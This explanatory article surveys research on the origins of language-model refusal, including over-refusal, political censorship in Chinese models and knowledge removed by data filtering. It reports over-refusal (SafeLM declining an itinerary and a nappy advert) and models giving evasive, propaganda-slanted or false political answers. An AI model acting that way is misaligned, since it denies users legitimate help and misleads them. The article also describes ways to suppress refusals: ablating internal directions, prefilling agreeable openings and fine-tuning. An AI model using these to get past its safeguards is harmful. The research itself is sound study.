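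All of LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts therefore cannot fully explain why base models refuse. However, LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the assistant built from it, gave long, moralising ones. Strengthening the base model's own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that the model doesn't understand the request or can't help, rather than that it shouldn't. Suppressing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals, although the same kind of intervention worked in Vicuna.

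These models differ in capability as well as in the age of their data. LLaMA 1 was less capable and sometimes just repeated the instruction. A follow-up test in the comments used another older model, Pythia-12B, which was pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. A commenter who looked in the Pile for text resembling one of Pythia's refusals found none.

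Pretrained models may learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. People online often reply that they can't help or don't know how, so a model predicting an assistant's next line will sometimes predict something similar. In that case, refusal begins in pretraining, and some of it would remain however a developer changed post-training. The refusals may instead come from assistant transcripts in the pretraining data. They would then originate in the post-training of a different model, and a developer could reduce them by removing those transcripts.

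Human writing and assistant transcripts probably both contribute. Judging by the older models, human writing is enough to produce some blunt and often incompetent refusals, but transcripts are the more natural explanation for the polished ones in newer models. A cleaner test would be to pretrain the same model twice, with and without assistant transcripts, and compare the refusals.

### Opening words in Olmo's base model

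Because Olmo 3's training data is public, researchers can look for the contamination directly. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from its pretraining data in which a paragraph begins with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". People often write the first two, but the third usually comes from an assistant. Mid-training, the later part of pretraining, also includes worked reasoning generated by other language models. Olmo's base model was therefore trained on a good deal of text by assistants.

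The researchers tested Olmo-3-7B on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. Sometimes they let the base model begin its own reply, and sometimes they supplied the first few words, as they did in their mathematics tests.

| Opening of the reply (% of replies) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
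| Apology | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| Opening that improved mathematics | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Agreeable opening | 17.7 | 3.6 | 56.5 |

With no apology supplied, the model answered the question about killing a Python process in all eight attempts. It refused all eight times when asked how to commit a massacre, once with the wording of a typical commercial assistant, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". When its reply began with a supplied apology, it refused nearly all the safe prompts as well. The automatic grader counted the apology as part of the reply, which may have inflated the refusal rate somewhat, but the model was clearly far less selective about what it refused.

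The opening that had improved the model's mathematics made it more selective in its refusals. Its replies typically began with reasoning about what the user wanted, and the reply in the massacre example described the question as "serious and illegal". The opening's meaning cannot explain this, because a version that differed only in spacing and punctuation reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to 38.3% and increased harmful replies to 42.4%. In two Qwen3 base models, the mathematics opening also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute such effects to the kinds of document each opening appeared in during training. Their experiments with edited training data support that explanation for mathematics, but they did not edit the data to change refusals.

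### Over-refusal mostly appears later

These base models refused many harmful requests but few harmless ones that sounded harmful. Yu and colleagues found over-refusal rates on XSTest of 0.8% in Llama-3-8B and 5.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B before safety training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusal raised them to 18.8% and 28.4%. The popular explanation, which attributes refusal to post-training, is therefore better supported for over-refusal than for refusal as a whole. Olmo's refusals of survey questions are an exception, perhaps because those questions ask for opinions.

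Yu and colleagues also tried limiting safety training to the components they had linked to refusal. Over-refusal then rose only to 1.6% in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. Training an equal number of randomly chosen components gave 2.8% and 5.6%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from changing less of the model rather than from targeting the components linked to refusal. The limited training also did little to reduce compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts. Llama complied with 62.0% of them, compared with 64.5% before safety training and 50.5% after ordinary safety training.

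### Teaching refusal during pretraining

Developers can also deliberately put refusals into pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used a language model to turn pages scoring 4 or 5 into a dataset of dialogues called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, one speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. For variety, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also rewrote the dialogues as moral lessons in the style of web articles, rephrased less harmful pages in an educational tone, and inserted warning tags into unsafe passages.

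Straight after pretraining, SafeLM gave harmful continuations to 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model pretrained on ordinary data. The prompts were unfinished pieces of text, so these figures don't show how often the model refused.

Maini and colleagues added the datasets one at a time to see what each contributed. They gave every version of the model the same safety fine-tuning before training it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

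| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Refusal dialogues in pretraining therefore had an effect that persisted through two later rounds of training. The second row is also relevant to Gemma 2. Removing harmful text made the model in that row slightly *more* compliant with harmful requests, which counts against the idea that filtering alone makes base models refuse, although compliance was measured after fine-tuning.

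Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained their model to monitor its own text instead. They divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to judge each one "safe" or "unsafe", and inserted the verdict after the passage. They followed each "unsafe" verdict with an end-of-text marker, so the model learned to stop partway through harmful output. Before any fine-tuning, this "safety reflection" cut harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. Li and colleagues used the prompts that Maini and colleagues had released, but even their ordinary model scored below SafeLM's 11%, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

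The benefit depended on what happened next. Li and colleagues tested four versions of the model against an attack designed to get past refusals:

| Stages that included safety verdicts | Harmful compliance under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| Post-training only | 18% |
| Both | 7% |

Using verdicts in pretraining made no difference under this attack unless post-training also used them. So a habit can start in pretraining, but its effect on the finished assistant can still depend on fine-tuning.

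It is less clear whether refusal training during pretraining causes over-refusal. Maini and colleagues mention a modest effect in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless requests about delicate topics found none. When Li and colleagues tested 300 everyday instructions, their automatic judge rated 88.7% of SafeLM's replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 96.0% for their own model. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the other two about 28%. Li and colleagues attribute these lower scores to "severe overrefusal". For example, SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was not "culturally appropriate", and it refused to write an advertisement for nappies.

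The examples are more striking than the numbers. SafeLM and the ordinary model differed in helpfulness by 15 replies out of 300, and the judge preferred SafeLM's replies to a reference answer more often than it preferred the ordinary model's (38% compared with 23%). The refused itinerary also had to avoid commas, and the refused advertisement had to be in JSON, a data format used by programmers. A small model that can't follow such formatting rules may apologize instead, so some of these refusals may reflect a lack of ability. Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM after its own safety fine-tuning, which differed from that of the other models, so they can't tell which stage of training made it refuse.

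### Installed, amplified or selected

Saying that a model acquired refusal in fine-tuning can mean at least three things. The first is that fine-tuning installed refusal in a model that had little or none. None of the models above is a clear case, since even Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. LLaMA 1 is a partial case, because the assistant trained from it seems to have learned new refusal mechanisms in addition to the base model's. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 assistant and found that training on the first words of refusals changes internal activity in ways that partly match the refusal direction. This match doesn't show whether training created that direction or strengthened an existing one.

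Fine-tuning may instead have *amplified* a tendency that the model already had, which is how Kissane and colleagues interpret Qwen and Gemma. Or it may have *selected* one kind of reply from the many that a base model can produce. Pythia went from 13% to 100% refusal when the prompt described a polite assistant, and Olmo's refusals changed with a few opening words. Neither change involved any training. The probability of a reply to a prompt $x$ is the product of two parts:

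$$p(\text{reply}\mid x) = p(\text{opening}\mid x)\times p(\text{rest}\mid x,\ \text{opening})$$

Selection mainly changes the first part, which could create over-refusal. Suppose fine-tuning raised the chance of an apologetic opening to a harmless question from 1% to 20% and changed nothing else. At Olmo's 89.1% rate of refusal after an apology, refusals that begin with an apology would rise from 0.9% to 17.8% of replies. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and found the largest changes in the first two tokens. They cite earlier work that found the changes from safety training were similarly concentrated.

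How easily refusals can be trained away depends on whether fine-tuning installed, amplified or selected them. If fine-tuning installed them, undoing its effects should leave a model that answers almost everything. If it amplified them, the base model's own refusals would remain, and base models can refuse close to half of harmful requests. If it selected them, a small amount of data that changes how replies begin could reduce refusals sharply, but the model could still produce them, and a different prompt could bring them back. Selection would also help explain why some base models refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning only on harmless instructions.

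## Political questions in Chinese models

Besides refusing harmful requests, models developed in China withhold political information, and their developers have a legal reason to make them do so. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a service that could sway public opinion. The restricted subjects include the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Much has been published about each of these subjects, so researchers can check whether a model that stops refusing gives correct answers.

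Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often models withhold this kind of information. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations per model.

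| Model | Questions refused when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models (GPT and Llama 2) | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models' replies tended to be shorter, and Baichuan's averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

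Pan and Xu also found answers that failed to convey the key facts at all, which they called "completely inaccurate". These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's replies, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Baichuan's figure was only 8%, perhaps because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the system that blocks foreign websites. The censorship reply looks like evasion. The description of Liu could be a deliberate falsehood, but it could equally be a guess by a model that had no information about him.

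### Censored text or later training

Chinese censors have deleted a great deal from the web, so a model pretrained on Chinese text may never have learned about some events. Its refusals could reflect missing knowledge rather than suppression. Pan and Xu tried to distinguish these two explanations.

They began by asking the same questions in English. They reasoned that if censored Chinese text were the main cause, the models should do much worse in Chinese. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This is weaker evidence against censored text as the main cause than it looks, because models don't store facts separately for each language, so a model that had never read about an event would fail in both.

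Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the Chinese and American models differed much less. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious about everything. But it does little to rule out censored pretraining text as an explanation, because information on these 30 subjects was probably in that text. Pan and Xu had checked that it was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Their count of refusals also includes replies such as "I do not know", which a model that lacked the information could give truthfully.

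ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study based on a version from before the 2023 rules, refused least, which fits later intervention. However, ChatGLM also came out of a university, which could explain the difference too, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish what caused the refusals.

Two models with the same pretraining offer a better comparison. DeepSeek made a smaller version of its R1 reasoning model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on output from the full-sized R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for subjects that each model refuses. Llama would discuss Taiwan, Tibet, protests and human rights in China, but DeepSeek's version would not. Because the pretraining was the same, the political refusals must have come from the fine-tuning. Refusals in the full-sized R1 could also come from pretraining,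 because DeepSeek chose that text too.

### Replies that avoid the question

A count of refusals can miss much of what these models withhold. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four recent Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. The share of evasive replies was 2% when the requests were in English and 23% when they were in Chinese. These replies typically sent the user to official channels or hedged the advice so heavily that it was of little use.

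Anyone who tested these models only in English, or counted only explicit refusals, would therefore have overestimated how much they help. The 23% is provisional, because AI reviewers coded the Chinese replies and the researchers haven't yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements. It also comes from requests for practical help, so it can't simply be added to Pan and Xu's refusal rates for questions of fact.

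Slanted answers are even harder to count. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had people classify four small models' replies to 16 provocative political prompts in Chinese. Each model answered every prompt twice, once unaltered and once with an unrelated part of its internal activity disabled, for a total of 32 replies per model. Disabling that part did not change how much propaganda the models produced. A reply could fall into more than one category.

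| Model | Refused | Repeated official propaganda | Evasive | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 94% | 12% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 12% | 0% | 3% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 9% | 59% | 34% |

GLM-4 refused most often of the four models but was by far the most accurate, so refusals alone are a misleading measure of censorship. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, was evasive in Chinese, so such evasiveness is not in itself a sign of Chinese censorship. A small model might also be vague because it knows little about the subject. The evasion column is the least reliable, since the two human readers agreed only moderately about which replies were evasive.

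Newer models may also be replacing refusals with slanted answers. On the same 16 prompts, Qwen3-8B refused four times. Two later Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the official line. These scores are rough, since in another of Frank's tests a human reader agreed with the same judge on only 14 of the 43 replies it labelled politically evasive. Still, political slant persists even in versions of Qwen trained to comply with every request, so answers can remain misleading after a model stops refusing.

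The same training may produce both refusals and answers that follow the official line. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. Rager and colleagues found that it left the reasoning blank before 96% of its refusals, and often did the same before long answers that matched official positions. Blank reasoning does not by itself cause refusals, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers made it skip its reasoning.

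### What the models know

The most direct way to find out whether a model is withholding facts is to get it to state them without supplying them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept 90 on which the larger model, Qwen3-32B, did especially badly. To grade the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the replies of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these topics freely, and had another model check them.

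Qwen3-32B refused only about 6% of the time, but about 37% of its replies contained at least one false claim. The gap is partly due to the researchers favouring questions that produced falsehoods over ones that the model always refused. The model also sometimes answered the same question correctly. When asked how government policy had affected Uyghur culture, for example, it usually gave the official account but occasionally described the restrictions. Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for hundreds of such facts.

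Casademunt and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of honest replies unrelated to China or politics. They pooled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73% in the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and by less in the larger one.

This is some of the best evidence that refusal does not reflect missing ability. The training data contained none of the facts, so the model must already have had them. The facts did not come from a Western model either, because examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples written by Western models.

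The result gives much less support to the claim that refusal in a particular field falls because of data from that field. The training examples did not come from a relevant field, and the method was supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. Even training on Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers, made the models more truthful about Chinese politics. When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek, the models became less truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that almost any further training might partly undo the censorship, or that following instructions well encourages honesty. Neither explanation fully accounts for the DeepSeek result, which suggests that a model can pick up another model's habits from answers that never mention politics.

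The Qwen models could also recognise their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier replies as if another model had written them and asked whether they were true. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. None of the methods stopped the false answers completely. Some of the remaining errors may be due to ignorance, but the researchers had no way to separate these from censorship that survived the training.

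### Disabling the censorship inside the model

Frank looked for the internal activity associated with political sensitivity. All nine models he examined could distinguish politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, including models that answered both freely. He then disabled that activity in four of the models and had people judge the replies. He reports that three gave accurate answers and the fourth gave made-up ones.

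There is less evidence for the three models than that summary suggests. This table pools replies from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, with 32 replies in each column.

| Type of reply | Unaltered models | Political censorship disabled | Safety refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Politically evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Disabling the censorship produced two more accurate replies out of 32, and nearly half were already accurate. One of the three models is Microsoft's, so only two are Chinese. The results show that the models had learned many of the facts and that the intervention did not damage this knowledge, but they don't show that the censorship had hidden much of it.

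In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the same kind of intervention ended the refusals, but only one of the 96 replies was accurate. Of these replies, 39% described the wrong event and another 20% gave the wrong date. The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of political openness under Mao. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with its tendency to censor them, so removing the tendency also removes the knowledge.

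General damage to the model may explain some of this. The 96 replies came from interventions of several strengths, and 19% were incoherent. But damage does not explain all of it, because disabling the activity linked to safety refusals left almost as many replies incoherent (15%) and never produced the wrong event.

Qwen3-8B may well have known about Tiananmen until the intervention disrupted that knowledge, because Casademunt and colleagues recovered most of the facts from a Qwen3 model of similar size using gentler training. Its invented answers after the refusals stopped would ordinarily suggest that it never had the knowledge. The two models are not identical, however, and nobody has tried both methods on the same one.

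Frank also tested whether different models share the same mechanism. When he used the activity identified in Qwen3-8B to alter GLM-4-9B, GLM's refusals fell only from five out of 48 to four. He could test only this pair, because the other models' internal dimensions did not match. GLM had so few refusals to begin with that an effect would have been hard to see. His other measurements do support the conclusion that the mechanisms differ, since the patterns in the two models had almost nothing in common.

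### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the parameters of R1 in January 2025, and within months two American companies had retrained it to answer political questions. R1 probably already contained the answers. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a later version ordinary questions, its answers included 26% of the facts they checked for. This rose to 92% when they changed the prompt without adding information about the topics.

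Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released *R1 1776*, its version of DeepSeek's R1, early in 2025. On the model page, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" but does not describe the training. According to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a dataset of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the company also collected factual responses. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method as fine-tuning on curated pairs of questions and answers.

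Microsoft released its own version, *MAI-DS-R1*, in April 2025. The model card lists about 350,000 examples in several languages on "topics with reported biases" and 110,000 examples from the safety data that the Allen Institute used for the supervised fine-tuning of Tulu 3.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on restricted or biased topics | About 40,000 prompts | About 350,000 examples |
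| Other data | None reported | 110,000 safety examples |
| Answers | Curated factual responses | Written by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Type of training data | Questions with answers | Questions with reasoning and answers |
| Reported result | Reasoning on a par with R1 | Answers most questions that R1 blocked |

Neither company appears to have used preference data. Both sets of examples pair a question with one answer to imitate, which is the format for supervised fine-tuning, and neither company mentions rejected responses. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 therefore show that data from a domain can reduce refusals in that domain, but they don't show that preference data can. Neither company reported a comparison with the same amount of unrelated training, and the Alpaca result suggests that such training alone would have produced some of the improvement.

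What the retraining can show depends on where the answers came from. Perplexity's examples contained the facts, so R1 1776 may have learned some of them during training. Microsoft used R1 to write the reasoning and answers in its examples. If the prompts did not include background information, the facts in MAI-DS-R1's training data must have come from R1, and the training mainly taught the model to state facts it had already learned. This is an inference, because Microsoft does not explain how it got R1 to answer questions that R1 normally blocks.

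Perplexity evaluated its model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. This is a better test than counting refusals, but it measures openness, not accuracy, and the company shows the results only as charts. Separate tests of mathematics and reasoning found no loss compared with R1. Microsoft reports that its own model answers most of the queries that R1 had blocked and outperformed R1 1776.

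### The refusals that came back

Rager and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in their search for forbidden topics, and found that its refusals depended on whether it had been quantized. Companies often quantize a model, rounding its parameters so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. The quantized model refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the unquantized model refused none of them. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the unquantized model described the protests and the crackdown, but the quantized model skipped its reasoning, apologised and said that it could not answer.

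This also affected paying customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the unquantized model during development but served the quantized one through its API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

Rounding a model's parameters adds no information about Chinese politics, so the tendency to refuse must have survived Perplexity's retraining, even though the unquantized model no longer showed it. The retraining may have lowered the refusal margin only slightly below zero on these questions, so that small rounding errors were enough to make refusal the more probable reply again. This is a guess, because nobody has published the margins, but it would fit the view that fine-tuning often makes some replies more likely without erasing the others.

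Rager and colleagues call the unquantized R1 1776 robust to censorship because their search found no political refusals. The same search on Tulu 3, whose safety data is public, found about five in six of the topics that Tulu had learned to refuse, so it could have missed a few forbidden topics in R1 1776. They also searched only for refusals and would not have detected slanted answers.

### Overlap with safety refusals

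Liu and colleagues tested whether political refusals depend on where a request is set, using sets of requests that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. If the refusals came from a general preference for withholding answers, these rates should have been similar. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed to official channels when the researchers changed the cities to Chinese ones.

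The models also refused 60% of requests for help with organising other people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed a political opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. A general reluctance to answer would not produce such a specific pattern. It resembles social media censorship in China, where earlier research found that censors were more concerned with collective action than with criticism.

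The restriction also extends to political criticism. The models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without asking to organise anyone, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of acting on them, three of the four correctly labelled political opinions as not involving organisation 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests.

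American models also refused more often when a request was set in China (23% of those requests and almost none of the others), so caution about China does not have to come from Chinese regulation. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally severe harmful ones, they could not show that Chinese models were disproportionately strict about politics. They estimated the extra strictness at 18 percentage points, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the more permissive American models. The evidence for a separate political restriction comes much more from changing one detail of a request to the same model than from comparing models from different countries.

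The retrained models also suggest that political and safety refusals are at least partly separate. DeepSeek's version of Llama gained political refusals that Llama lacked, while both models refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. Microsoft trained R1 on 110,000 safety examples while reducing its political refusals. If both kinds of refusal came from one disposition, the safety examples should have made the political refusals harder to reduce. They may have done so to some extent, since Microsoft did not report the separate effects of the safety and political data.

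Frank compared the internal activity associated with political questions and with harmful requests. In four of five models, the two patterns were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the similarity was 0.93 for a narrow set of political prompts but only 0.16 for a broader set, so the result depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

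Some evidence still suggests that safety refusals and political censorship are connected. Frank reports that in Qwen3-8B, disabling the activity linked to safety refusals also reduced political censorship, although 35% of the replies were still refusals. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave more correct facts about Chinese politics after their general refusals were removed. But those models were also lightly fine-tuned to repair damage from the removal, and ordinary fine-tuning alone makes the models more truthful, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing the refusals.

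A model could recognise political and harmful requests separately but use some of the same mechanisms to produce the refusal. Training on political answers could then leave most safety refusals unchanged, but weakening the shared mechanisms would reduce both kinds of refusal.

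## When refusal does reflect missing ability

The Chinese models had learned most of the facts they withheld. But a model can seem just as unwilling to answer in Hausa, a West African language, because it has little ability in the language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba assistant with no extra training in Hausa, refused all 500 harmful prompts they gave it in Hausa.

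Few of these replies were refusals in the ordinary sense. Another AI model judged each reply safe or unsafe, and any reply that gave no harmful help counted as a refusal. For example, when asked how to steal candles from a shop, the assistant produced a muddled description of the shop. The judge rated 96.2% of the replies as low quality, meaning incoherent, in the wrong language or unrelated to the prompt.

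The assistant scored 0.256 for helpfulness on 200 harmless prompts, where a helpful answer earns 1 and a partly helpful one 0.5. An assistant that was merely cautious would have done well on these prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the assistant as unhelpful 74.4% of the time, but that figure is the shortfall in its score and doesn't measure the share of unhelpful replies. When asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet), the assistant answered in Chinese. A model with so little Hausa can't give harmful instructions in it, so the perfect safety score mostly reflects weak command of the language. Giving the model the same prompts in English would have tested this directly, but the study did not do this.

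The researchers then trained the model on a safety dataset translated from English. It had 10,000 prompts, and people had corrected the translations of 3,000 of them.

| Version of the model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness score | Quality of replies to harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Hausa training | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
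| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in better Hausa, but also made it refuse many more harmless prompts. The model's factual accuracy did not improve with its Hausa. After training on all 10,000 examples, it described *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals and invented a name for the emir of Kano. The judge rated both answers helpful and high quality, so even the low helpfulness scores may be too high.

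DPO brought refusals of harmless prompts back down, but the garbled Hausa returned. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected replies and does not reward fluent writing. But the DPO versions closely resemble the model before fine-tuning, in both their scores and the wording of their sample replies. DPO may have undone most of the fine-tuning, in which case the model refused less because it had lost the ability to refuse in Hausa.

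The refusal column also conflicts with the helpfulness column. If the untrained model had refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts and its other replies were all at least partly helpful, its helpfulness score would have been at least 0.45. The judge was instructed to count unhelpful non-answers as refusals, so the true refusal rate under that definition should be much higher than 9.6%. There is strong evidence that the model had poor Hausa, but no strong evidence of how DPO changed its refusals.

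### Subjects left out of pretraining

Researchers can also create a capability gap on purpose by filtering a subject out of the pretraining data, so they know roughly what the model has never read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biology relevant to biological weapons. The filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

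The filtered models did no better than chance on harmless questions that draw on related knowledge when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject, but still did worse than the unfiltered model. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

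None of these models had any safety fine-tuning, or even training as an assistant, so learned refusal can't explain the low scores. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account from EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the work, concludes that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject is unlikely to help with it even if it never refuses.

Training a model to refuse less can make it more likely to begin with "The answer is" than with "I'm sorry". The words that follow still depend on what the model has learned. If it never learned the fact, it will continue with a plausible guess.

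Rathi and Radford (2026) give examples of those guesses in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat. The filtered models answered health questions willingly, but their answers were almost always wrong. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The models scored near chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

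Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse health questions while answering everyday ones. The model that had never seen the medical words refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering everyday questions. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions that it could not have answered anyway. To a user, these refusals would look the same as withholding knowledge, but training the model to stop refusing would lead it to make up medical answers.

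The method of filtering matters. A model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed refused everyday questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that removing only the medical words makes the two kinds of question easy to tell apart, because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

Filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The largest models trained without medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on questions about harmful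 capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance-level performance, and the model kept its useful abilities.

Data filters also remove harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the targeted text, but only 44% of what it removed was text it was meant to catch. The resulting gap in a model's knowledge can extend into neighbouring subjects that nobody meant to restrict.

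Filtering seems to work less well against dispositions than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can try to comply with a harmful request without knowing any. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits a result from Maini and colleagues, whose model became slightly more compliant after pretraining on only the safest pages.

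### How long the gap lasts

Further training on an unrelated subject is an unusually good test of whether a model lacks knowledge or is suppressing it, because such training can weaken suppression but can't supply facts the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with a model that had learned the biology and then had training designed to disrupt its use of that knowledge. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the second model's scores soon recovered, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Casademunt and colleagues had seen a similar recovery in Qwen, which became more truthful about Chinese politics after training on everyday instructions.

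Training on the missing subject narrows the gap but doesn't close it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and EleutherAI describes the results as still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The post-training safeguards the researchers tested failed far sooner. However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power.

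Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such training run costs about $50. They left viral proteins out of the pretraining data for their own models, which have up to 3 billion parameters and predict protein sequences instead of text. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering may be harder to undo in larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not a durable safeguard against someone who has the relevant data.

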